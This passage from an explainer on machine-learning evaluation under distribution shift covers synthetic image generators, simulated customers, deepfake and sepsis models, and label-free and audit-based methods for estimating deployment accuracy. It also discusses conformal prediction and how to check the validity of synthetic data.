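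Changing the generator can make much more difference than their correlation might suggest. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) compared 13 generators released between 2022 and 2025. They used each one to generate pictures of 200 ImageNet classes, trained classifiers on the pictures, and kept the version of each classifier with the lowest loss on held-out generated pictures. They then tested it on 10,000 photographs. When the prompts contained only the class name, classifiers trained on pictures from newer generators tended to do worse on photographs, even though newer generators draw more realistic pictures and follow prompts more closely.

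They found the same trend when they trained networks to find objects in a picture and draw boxes around them. The score is average precision, which is 100 for a perfect network:

| Source of training pictures | Released | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | 20.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 11.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | February 2024 | 11.0 |
| Flux-dev | August 2024 | 6.5 |
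| Lumina 2 | January 2025 | 6.1 |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 3.1 |

A model produced the reference boxes for both the photographs and the generated pictures, so these scores measure agreement with pseudo-labels. The absolute values are therefore doubtful, but the use of pseudo-labels probably doesn't explain why the scores fall by nearly three quarters from the oldest generator to the newest.

Testing in the opposite direction helps explain the decline. Classifiers trained on photographs recognised the generated pictures fairly well, so a typical generated picture looks like what its prompt asked for, but the collection as a whole lacks variety. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured variety by coverage, here the share of photographs that an image-comparison network places close to at least one generated picture. Classifiers trained on generated pictures with higher coverage did better on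 photographs.

Detailed prompts raised both coverage and accuracy, but Adamkiewicz and colleagues wrote them by having a model describe real photographs. They call this a best case, because a developer with no photographs has nothing to describe. Odunlami and colleagues wrote their prompts the same way, so their strong correlations probably come from favourable conditions. Qwen-Image gave them their highest r² but had the worst result in the table above, where the prompts were only class names.

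Unlike most tests on withheld sources, this study also isolated one cause. Many generators contain a component that compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs it. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through this component and trained classifiers on the reconstructions. Accuracy on untouched photographs fell from 73.0% to about 70%. When the classifiers could use only fine detail, accuracy fell from 51.6% to about 37%. Compression alone therefore lowers accuracy by about 3 percentage points, mainly by damaging fine detail, even when the pictures have all the variety of real photographs.

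### Simulated users

A developer can cheaply test a software agent that talks to customers, for example to change a booking, by having a language model play the customer. Real customers may leave out details, change their minds or stop replying, and the simulated one may do these things too rarely. An agent trained on conversations with the same simulator would then do well in the test because training and testing share the same flaw, as when a robot is trained and tested in a simulator with the wrong friction.

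Giving the agent the same tasks with simulated and human customers would measure the difference. Suppose it completes 80% of 200 tasks with simulated customers and 65% of 200 with people. The difference is 15 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9. If the developer assigns the tasks at random, this difference can be attributed to the kind of customer, because nothing else differs systematically. But people paid to play customers may be more patient than people with a real flight to catch, so the test wouldn't show how the agent copes with real customers.

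### Deepfakes in circulation

Field tests use cases from actual use, so researchers don't have to guess how deployment will differ. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had suspected of being deepfakes, meaning media that AI has generated or altered to deceive. Most of the material came through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service for journalists and later the general public, or from posts flagged by users of the social network X. It comes from 88 websites and covers 52 languages.

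They tested three publicly available detectors each for video, audio and images on the academic datasets from the detectors' original papers and on the new collection. The detectors' AUCs were close to 1 on the academic datasets, but on the new collection the highest was 0.58 and many were close to 0.5, the level of guessing. On average the AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images.

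Errors in the new labels can't explain such a large fall. A team of seven labelled the media by tracing original sources and looking for signs of manipulation, and its leader rechecked about a tenth of the labels. The leader disagreed with the original label on 6.6% to 9% of items, mostly about whether to call an item "unknown". Real and fake were confused in at most 2.1% of cases. However, the team sometimes required two commercial detectors to agree before labelling an audio clip fake, so the scores of commercial audio detectors may be inflated.

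How the media were collected matters more. People tend to submit a video when they can't tell whether it is real, so hard cases are over-represented, as Chandra and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a detector that is right on 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones would be 91.5% accurate on all media in circulation if 10% of them were hard, but only 70.5% accurate on submissions if 70% of those were hard. Submissions are the right test for a checking service, but a social network that scans every upload would need a different sample. Chandra and colleagues also left out items they couldn't label, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

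The study doesn't show why the detectors failed, because several things changed at once. The new media came from newer generators and included more languages, more kinds of scene and alterations beyond the face. Training the detectors further on 60% of the collection improved their scores on the other 40%, so part of the loss came from a lack of suitable training data. But this improvement was measured on media from the same source as the training data, and it may not last as the generators change. Commercial detectors also did better than the public ones, though neither they nor the retrained detectors were as accurate as human forensic analysts.

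### A sepsis model in hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 a team led by Andrew Wong tested the model on patients outside the developer's data. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the AUC was 0.63, lower than earlier reports had suggested. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

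Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests of this first version, from slightly worse than chance to good. One hospital's result was therefore a poor guide to another's. Hospitals that doubt a model also have more reason to test it and publish the results, so the published results may be worse than the average hospital's.

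Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions at four US health systems, using 227,091 patient encounters, of which 7,401 met the criteria for sepsis. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version at three sites of its own. The four health systems' results for the new version were:

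| Health system | Encounters | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 32,642 | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 36,211 | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 54,420 | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the results were within the developer's range everywhere except Michigan, where they were slightly below it. On the same patients, the first version's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84. The first version used the same fixed coefficients everywhere, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, but each health system tuned the second version on its own past patients before using it. The test of the second version is therefore closer to a same-source test on later patients, and it doesn't show how well the model would work at a hospital that skipped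 the tuning.

It also leaves the cause of the first version's failures unsettled. Wong and colleagues suggest three possible causes: the model used antibiotic prescriptions as a predictor, the developer had tested it against labels that didn't match the clinical definition of sepsis, and it didn't generalise well between hospitals. A prescription often means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on one gives little warning. The second version uses a different type of model, definition of sepsis and tuning, so comparing the two versions can't show which change helped most.

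The AUCs in the table treat each encounter as one case. When Wong and colleagues instead tested whether sepsis followed within four hours of each prediction, made every 15 minutes, the AUCs fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. A developer and a hospital that counted differently could therefore report different results for the same patients without any distribution shift. The test also excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour before a blood count was available, and these made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at the four systems.

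Using a model can change the outcomes it is meant to predict. In this study, the second version sent alerts to doctors, while the first ran silently. The definition of sepsis requires, among other things, that a doctor order a culture and start antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to do both, so that a borderline patient is counted as having sepsis. This would make the second version look more accurate than it was. The effect was probably small, because the rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level after the hospitals introduced that version.

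As with the image detectors, the model ranked patients well, but its cutoff didn't transfer between hospitals. A cutoff of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while catching the same share at Emory took a cutoff of 37. With Emory's cutoff, Michigan would have missed many more of its cases, even though the model's AUC there was 0.82. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

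## Trials of methods that detect shift or estimate accuracy

A hospital that wants to test a sepsis model on its own patients has to find out which of them had sepsis. Developers often have the inputs from deployment long before anyone labels them correctly, and sometimes nobody ever does. Some methods for detecting shift or estimating accuracy use only those inputs, while others also need a few hundred or a few thousand trusted labels.

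### Telling development data from deployment data

A classifier two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs come from the same distribution. The developer labels development inputs 0 and deployment inputs 1, trains a classifier on half of the pooled data and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the distributions are the same, the classifier can only guess, so with equal numbers of development and deployment inputs, its accuracy on n held-out inputs will be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 50/√n percentage points. For 2,000 held-out inputs, the standard deviation is 1.1 points, so an accuracy of 55% would be very strong evidence of a difference.

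Strong evidence of a difference isn't evidence of a large difference. With 100,000 held-out inputs, an accuracy of 50.5% would also be significant. Let A be the accuracy of the best possible classifier. Under covariate shift, the error of any system can then differ between development and deployment by at most

2A − 1.

The limit is 1 point for A = 50.5% and 50 points for A = 75%. A trained classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound on the limit.

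The change in error can be anywhere below the limit, including zero, as with the dark pixel that separates two sets of screenshots but doesn't matter for the task. The test can also miss a serious failure, such as a reassigned keyboard shortcut that leaves the screen unchanged. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, note that larger shifts don't consistently go with lower accuracy, so methods that estimate accuracy from the distance between datasets have the same problem.

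The test is more useful for finding out what has changed. A developer can look at the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to deployment. If they stand out only because of the date in the corner of the screen, the developer can cover the date and run the test again.

### A proposal for training on tomorrow's data

*Synthesizing training data*, an Arbital essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, proposes using a classifier of this kind as part of a larger system, but reports no experiments.

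The system at the centre is an actor, which learns to predict what action a human would recommend. Each morning, people label observations from earlier days and the actor trains on them. It then works without supervision for the rest of the day. The tasks change over time, partly because AI systems change the world they work in, so the actor may meet observations that could not have come from any earlier day. Christiano adds three more learning systems:

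- The **distinguisher** estimates whether an observation comes from the training data or from actual use. If it is more than 99% sure that the observation comes from use, the system stops and warns the user.
- The **synthesizer** tries to produce observations that the distinguisher will take for tomorrow's. People label these, and the actor trains on them.
- The **censor** hides as little of each real observation as it can while leaving the distinguisher at least 1% unsure.

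If the distinguisher is ideal and gives both kinds of data equal weight, the 99% threshold means it accepts only observations whose density ratio is at most 99. As long as the right answers haven't changed, the share of cases in use that the system both accepts and gets wrong is then at most 99 times its error on the training distribution. This bound guarantees a share below 1% only if the training error is below about 0.01%.

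A real distinguisher has to be at least as good as the actor at detecting unfamiliar data. Otherwise the actor might detect that an observation could never have appeared in training and behave strangely, while the distinguisher accepts the observation. Christiano therefore trains the two on data from the same period. He also expects the distinguisher to reject far too many observations, since any observation that includes a calendar shows its date.

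The synthesizer is meant to solve the calendar problem by producing training examples with tomorrow's date. It can start from old observations and alter them, but Christiano expects the task to be hard. In his example, the pope publishes a cryptographically signed message every morning. No synthesizer can forge the signature in advance, so the censor has to hide it. Hiding more complicated details would need a censor that can rewrite or summarise an observation, which he calls "completely outlandish given existing learning techniques". People would also have to judge which of two censored versions had kept the useful information, and they might not know what was important.

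Christiano asks whether the synthesizer can anticipate the next day's data, or whether the censor will have to hide so much that the task becomes impossible. Better generative models make it easier to produce realistic observations, but the synthesizer also has to predict what will be new. He calls the scheme "not very good" and offers it as a sign that the difficulty is practical rather than fundamental.

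### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Other methods try to estimate a system's accuracy in deployment from unlabelled inputs. A simple one takes the model's average confidence as its accuracy, but models often remain confident on inputs they get wrong. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, or ATC, which works as follows:

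1. Measure the model's accuracy on a labelled hold-out from the development data.
2. Choose a confidence threshold so that the share of hold-out examples above it equals that accuracy.
3. Estimate accuracy in deployment as the share of deployment inputs above the same threshold.

Suppose the model gets 90% of the held-out examples right, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 90% of the held-out examples. If its confidence is above 0.7 on 78% of deployment inputs, its estimated accuracy in deployment is 78%.

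The examples above the threshold don't all have to be right. For any set of inputs,

share above the threshold − accuracy = share confident but wrong − share unconfident but right.

On the hold-out set, the threshold makes the share of confident mistakes equal to the share of unconfident right answers. The accuracy estimate remains exact in deployment if the two shares stay equal, even if both grow. But if 15% of deployment inputs are confident mistakes and 5% are unconfident right answers, the estimate is 10 points too high.

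Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text classifiers. They compared it with average confidence and with a method that trains the same model twice, using different random choices, and takes the rate at which the two versions disagree as the error. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points, after a standard adjustment of the models' confidence on the hold-out:

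| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, noise, blur and similar damage | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
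| Non-living things, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC did best in every row. The paper's text gives ATC's error on the standard benchmarks as 0.4 to 5.8 points, but its table lists 7.1 for online comments. The errors were much larger for new subtypes, where a model might learn the class "dog" from some breeds and then face others. Developers most need an accuracy estimate when a generator leaves out part of deployment, and ATC is least reliable there because that problem resembles new subtypes.

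Garg and colleagues also analysed a toy problem in which the model uses one reliable feature and one that is only correlated with the right answer. ATC estimates accuracy correctly when only the strength of that correlation changes, but overestimates it when the reliable feature's values move closer to the boundary between the classes. They prove that no method can work for every kind of shift, so each one depends on some assumption about what has changed, even if its developers don't state it.

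### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Baek and colleagues (2022) found a better way to use agreement between models, which they called agreement-on-the-line. Earlier work had plotted many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data and found that, after a standard transformation of the percentages, the points often lie close to a straight line. Fitting that line requires labels for both kinds of data. Baek and colleagues found that, for neural networks, the rates at which pairs of models agree on the two kinds of data tend to lie on nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels.

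Leaving out the transformation, suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of development inputs and 75% of deployment inputs, and another pair agrees on 80% and 60%. Both points lie on the line

deployment rate = 1.5 × development rate − 60.

A model with 92% hold-out accuracy would then have an estimated deployment accuracy of 78%. When accuracies didn't follow a line in the experiments, agreement rates usually didn't either, so scattered agreement rates are a reason not to trust the estimate.

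The match between the two lines is an empirical regularity that could fail for models that share a mistake. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, point out that agreement can rise even when predictions are consistently wrong. Imitation systems seem especially exposed to this, because policies trained on one labeller's actions may all learn its errors and then agree on them.

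### Newer estimates without labels

Deng and colleagues compared 12 measures that use only a model's predicted probabilities. They argue that a model that handles new data well should be confident about each input and spread its predictions across the classes. Under shift, models often assign too many inputs to a few classes.

The measure that did best overall, the nuclear norm, reflects both properties. It puts the predictions into a matrix P with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of k classes, and adds up the matrix's singular values, which describe how much the rows vary in independent directions. The scaled score is

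(sum of singular values of P) / sqrt(min(n, k) · n).

With two classes and 100 inputs, a model that confidently puts half the inputs in each class scores 1. One that confidently puts them all in one class scores 0.71, and one that always gives each class a probability of 50% scores 0.5.

If all 100 inputs did belong to one class, a perfect model would also score 0.71. Deng and colleagues found that such measures remain reliable under moderate imbalance between classes but can fail when it is severe. This is a drawback for software agents, because most of their recorded actions are clicks. Deng and colleagues also judge the measures by how closely each one follows accuracy across datasets. To convert a score into a percentage accuracy, a developer still needs labelled data from several shifted sources, and the conversion may be inaccurate for another kind of shift.

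Li and colleagues use CLIP, a general model trained on a very wide range of images and captions, as an outside source of information. Their method rescales CLIP's predictions to match the tested model's level of confidence, then averages the two models' predictions, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. It scores the tested model on each input by how well its prediction matches this average, then converts the scores into an accuracy estimate using a threshold chosen the same way as ATC's.

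Over 18 combinations of dataset and shift, the new method's estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, compared with 6.7 for the best older method and about 8.5 for ATC. It was the most accurate in six of the 18. On handwritten digits it was off by 12.4 points, while plain average confidence was off by 2.0. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with random predictions, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly better than ATC, so much of the method's accuracy doesn't come from CLIP's knowledge.

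The two papers report very different errors for ATC. For natural changes to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Garg and colleagues report an average error of about 3 points, while Li and colleagues report about 12. Li and colleagues used a partly different set of networks and included copies saved at several stages of training, which may explain the gap. A developer therefore can't assume that an estimator's published error will hold for a new model, and measuring the error on that model requires labelled data from deployment.

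All of these trials concern classifiers. A policy could be confident and still fail, for example by never starting to move a robot arm. A person watching the unlabelled recordings would notice this at once, but a confidence score might not reveal it.

### What an audit sample buys

An audit sample avoids any assumption about the kind of shift, because the developer simply counts the errors on random deployment cases. For an accuracy p measured on n cases, the usual 95% margin is

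1.96 × sqrt(p(1 − p)/n).

With 400 cases and an accuracy of 90%, the square root is 0.015 and the margin is about 3 points. That is less than half the 6.8 points from Hoeffding's inequality, but this formula is an approximation that is accurate only when the sample contains a fair number of errors. With 100 cases the margin would be about 6 points, and with 1,600 it would be about 1.5 points.

These margins can be compared with the errors of the label-free methods only if both use the same measure. If the true accuracy is 90%, an audit of just 15 random cases is off by 6.4 points on average, about the same as the lowest average error that Li and colleagues report. Even at an accuracy of 50%, where sampling error is greatest, about 40 cases are enough to match that figure. Matching ATC's error of 2.7 points on satellite images would take about 180 labels at an accuracy of 70%. Label-free estimates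 are still useful for daily monitoring between audits, or where each label is very expensive.

An overall audit measures accuracy imprecisely for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of deployment, a sample of 400 contains about 20 of its members, and the margin of error for that group at 90% accuracy is 13 points. Very rare errors are also hard to measure. If an audit of 400 cases finds none, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. In an audit of a policy, each case should be a whole run with the policy in control.

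### Correcting a model's guesses

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 to combine a small labelled sample with a large unlabelled one. Suppose a judge model guesses whether each of an agent's actions was wrong. Write z = 1 if the action was really wrong and 0 otherwise, and ẑ for the judge's guess. The estimated error is

average of ẑ over all N recorded actions + average of (z − ẑ) over the n audited ones.

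The first average has very little sampling error but includes the judge's bias. The second estimates that bias from trusted labels and removes it.

Suppose the judge flags 12% of 100,000 actions. In an audit of 400 random actions, it wrongly flags 12 good ones and misses 4 bad ones. The correction is (4 − 12)/400, or −2 points, so the estimated error is 10%. The margin is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.9 from the audit alone, which would need about 900 cases to do as well. (Treating the actions as independent makes both margins too small if they come from a few long runs.)

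The judge helps here because it is wrong less often than the agent. If it were wrong on 15% of actions, the margin would be 3.8 points and the developer would do better to ignore it. A later version of the method weights the judge by how well it matches the labels, so a poor judge does little harm. More unlabelled recordings would hardly change the margin in this example, since nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 labels.

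Pseudo-labels alone could only place a policy's error within a range, and that range remained very wide even when the labeller was audited first. Prediction-powered inference estimates the error more precisely from the same labels because it combines the policy's and the judge's results on each case. It requires the audited cases to be a random sample of the recorded ones, so it can't use labelled data from contractors or another hospital.

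### Prediction sets that allow for hard cases

Trusted labels from a random sample of deployment cases also restore conformal prediction's coverage guarantee after an unknown shift. But the guarantee is only an average over all cases. If the model is right on the 90% of cases that resemble its training data, the prediction sets can meet a 90% guarantee while omitting the correct answer in all the others.

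*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses part of the labelled sample to train a second model that predicts when the old one will be wrong. This audit model can use the input itself, the old model's confidence and the distance to the training data. The rest of the labels calibrate the prediction sets. One version of the method corrects the old model's probabilities using the audit model's output. Another groups inputs by the old model's predicted reliability and makes the sets large enough to reach 90% coverage in every group.

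The tests used tissue images, where the old model had learned to find tumours at one hospital and 10% of the new images came from another. They also used damaged photographs and artificial data, with labelled samples of 200 to 5,000 cases. Ordinary conformal prediction reached 90% coverage on average but fell short on inputs where the old model was unreliable. The audited versions did better on those inputs without making the prediction sets much larger. Retraining the old model on the new labels also helped, but it gave needlessly large sets when there were few labels.

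The guarantee for groups applies to the groups that the audit model forms. For the truly unreliable inputs, the guaranteed coverage falls by as much as

1.1 × (share of inputs in the wrong group) / (share of inputs that are truly unreliable).

If 10% of inputs are truly unreliable and the audit model misclassifies 2% of all inputs, the guarantee falls by 22 points to 68%. With few labels, the audit model may make many such errors, which Zhou and colleagues name as the method's main weakness.

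Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study a stricter guarantee, that prediction sets contain the right answer at least 90% of the time for every class. Listing every class in every set would meet this guarantee, so they ask how many deployment labels are needed to make the sets useful too.

Each class needs its own cutoff, based on the scores that the model gave to the right answer in m labelled examples of that class. The highest of those scores falls below the correct cutoff with probability 0.9^m. Han and colleagues want all the cutoffs to be safe together with 95% confidence, and with 60 classes they allow each one a failure probability of 0.05/120. That requires

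m ≥ ln(0.05/120) / ln(0.9) = 73.9,

or 74 labels per class and 4,440 in total. With fewer, the method has to include the class in every set. A single cutoff for all classes together would need only 29 labels by the same reasoning.

Those 74 labels only make it possible to leave a class out. Accurate cutoffs need more labels, and the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of classes and with 1/e², where e is the acceptable error in the cutoff. Halving e takes four times as many labels. Han and colleagues prove that no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can do better than this rate in the worst case. Unlabelled inputs don't reduce the number of labels needed when the shift can take any form.

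Their experiments show why a developer might accept larger sets in return for the stricter guarantee. A system that recognises 60 human actions was tested on people who weren't in its training data. With a single cutoff set on the old data, its sets contained the right action 88% of the time on average but only 70% of the time for the worst class. Setting a separate cutoff for each class, again on the old data, raised the worst class to 77%. When the sensor changed as well, the average fell to about 50% and the worst class to zero. With 79 deployment labels per class, the guaranteed sets were 4.4 times as large as sets calibrated on the same labels without the joint guarantee, and with 149 they were 2.3 times as large.

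Random sampling requires many labels when a class is rare. If an action makes up 0.5% of deployment cases, collecting 74 examples of it takes about 14,800 random cases. A few hundred labels are enough to estimate overall accuracy, but a guarantee for each of a software agent's rarer actions could take tens of thousands.

### Judging generated records against real ones

A developer with too few examples of a rare class often generates more. The best-known method is SMOTE. In medical data, it creates an artificial record by picking a point between the records of two real patients with the rare condition. A common check is to find the real record nearest to each artificial one and see whether that patient had the condition.

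Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, point out that the nearest record is often one of the two from which SMOTE built the artificial patient. Such a record always has the condition, so the check is biased towards passing. They propose a split test instead:

1. Divide the real records of each class at random into halves A and B.
2. Give the generator only half A.
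3. Find the record in half B that is nearest to each artificial one, and count how often it belongs to the common class.
4. Repeat with other random splits and average the results.

On three medical datasets, 30, 14 and 19 of 91 generation methods passed the old check, and none passed the split test. To find out which check was right, Hassanat and colleagues hid real cases of the rare class from the generators, then compared those cases with the artificial records. On four datasets, the split test's estimate of the share of invalid records was off by an average of 4 to 5 percentage points, and the old check's by 13 to 59. One of their earlier generators keeps only records that pass the old check, so it scores perfectly on that check, but up to 88% of its output was invalid according to the split test.

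The test can also class real records as "invalid". Suppose 30% of patients with certain measurements have a complication. A real patient with those measurements and the complication mostly has neighbours without it, so the test will usually count that patient as invalid. When Hassanat and colleagues put real cases of the rare class through the split test, it classed between 18% and 84% of them as invalid, depending on the dataset, and the best generators did about as well as the real data. A high share of invalid records may therefore mean only that the classes overlap. The fair measure of a generator is how much worse its records score than real ones in the same test.

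The test also needs enough withheld records. With only 35 from the rare class, it overstated the share of invalid records by 28 percentage points on one dataset and 53 on another. The test covers tables of measurements with two classes, and finding a meaningful nearest neighbour for a robot video would be harder. But holding real data back from the generator would also work for videos.

Both halves in the split test come from the same source, so the test detects a generator that stays too close to its own examples but can miss a distribution shift. Hassanat and colleagues therefore advise developers to measure validity where the model will be used.

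### Synthetic test sets

Hassanat and colleagues conclude that synthetic data "cannot certify itself". Their proof compares two populations that differ only in a region so rare that the real sample will probably miss it. If a generator puts all its output in that region, every synthetic record could be valid in one population and invalid in the other, and the developer's data would look the same in both cases.

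Van Breugel and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023). They trained generators on real records and tested models on the synthetic data. For small groups, the synthetic test sets often gave better accuracy estimates than the few real records alone. The synthetic sets also gave useful estimates under simulated shifts, such as a change in patients' ages.

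A synthetic test can be more accurate than a real one for a small group because it reduces sampling error, though it adds bias. Suppose a group has 20 real records and the model's accuracy on it is 90%. An estimate from those records is typically off by 6.7 points. A generator that has also learned from the larger groups can produce thousands of records for this one. If the estimate from those synthetic records is typically off by 4 points, mostly through bias, the synthetic test is the better choice. With more than about 55 real records, the real test becomes more accurate, and generating more synthetic records won't change that.

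The two results differ in what they assume about cases that the real data barely covers. Van Breugel and colleagues assume that the generator has learned how the other features and the right answers depend on group or age, and that this relationship holds in the cases being tested. Hassanat and colleagues' proof allows any relationship in the region the sample missed. A developer can't tell from synthetic records whether van Breugel and colleagues' assumptions hold. Van Breugel and colleagues themselves needed real records to check that their estimates were good.

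Hospital A could generate a test set in which 70% of patients are over 65, as at hospital B. This set would give a good estimate of a model's accuracy at hospital B if older patients at the two hospitals are alike and hospital A has enough of them to train the generator. If hospital B's older patients have conditions that hospital A never treats, the generated test set will omit those conditions.

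Developers can also use synthetic tests to search for weaknesses without treating the scores as estimates of real accuracy. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes this use as a probe, in which the developer changes one thing, such as the weather in a simulated scene, and keeps the rest fixed. If a system stops finding vehicles when the simulator adds fog, the developer knows to collect real recordings in fog next. A system that still finds them could fail in real fog, because the simulated fog may be too simple.
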